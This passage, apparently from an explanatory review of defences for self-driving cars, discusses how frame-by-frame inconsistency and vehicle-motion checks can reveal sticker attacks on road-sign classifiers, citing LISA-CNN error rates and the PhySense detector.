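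The method depends on the attack having inconsistent effects across frames, and the sign videos suggest that some attacks are more consistent than others. LISA-CNN classified 22.3% of the stickered yield frames correctly, but only 1.6% of the stickered stop frames. If a car's classifier mistook a stop sign for the same speed limit sign in nearly every frame, the car might drive smoothly through the junction. The method also can't react until the car's movement has begun to change, and it relies on the motion sensors being accurate.

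Voting averages out disagreement between frames, while the motion check of Han and colleagues uses the effect of that disagreement on the car as the sign of an attack. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) also rely on consistency in PhySense, which detects misclassified objects by reasoning about several aspects of a scene. They tested it on simulated datasets and in real-world driving, and report that it withstands attackers who adapt to it.
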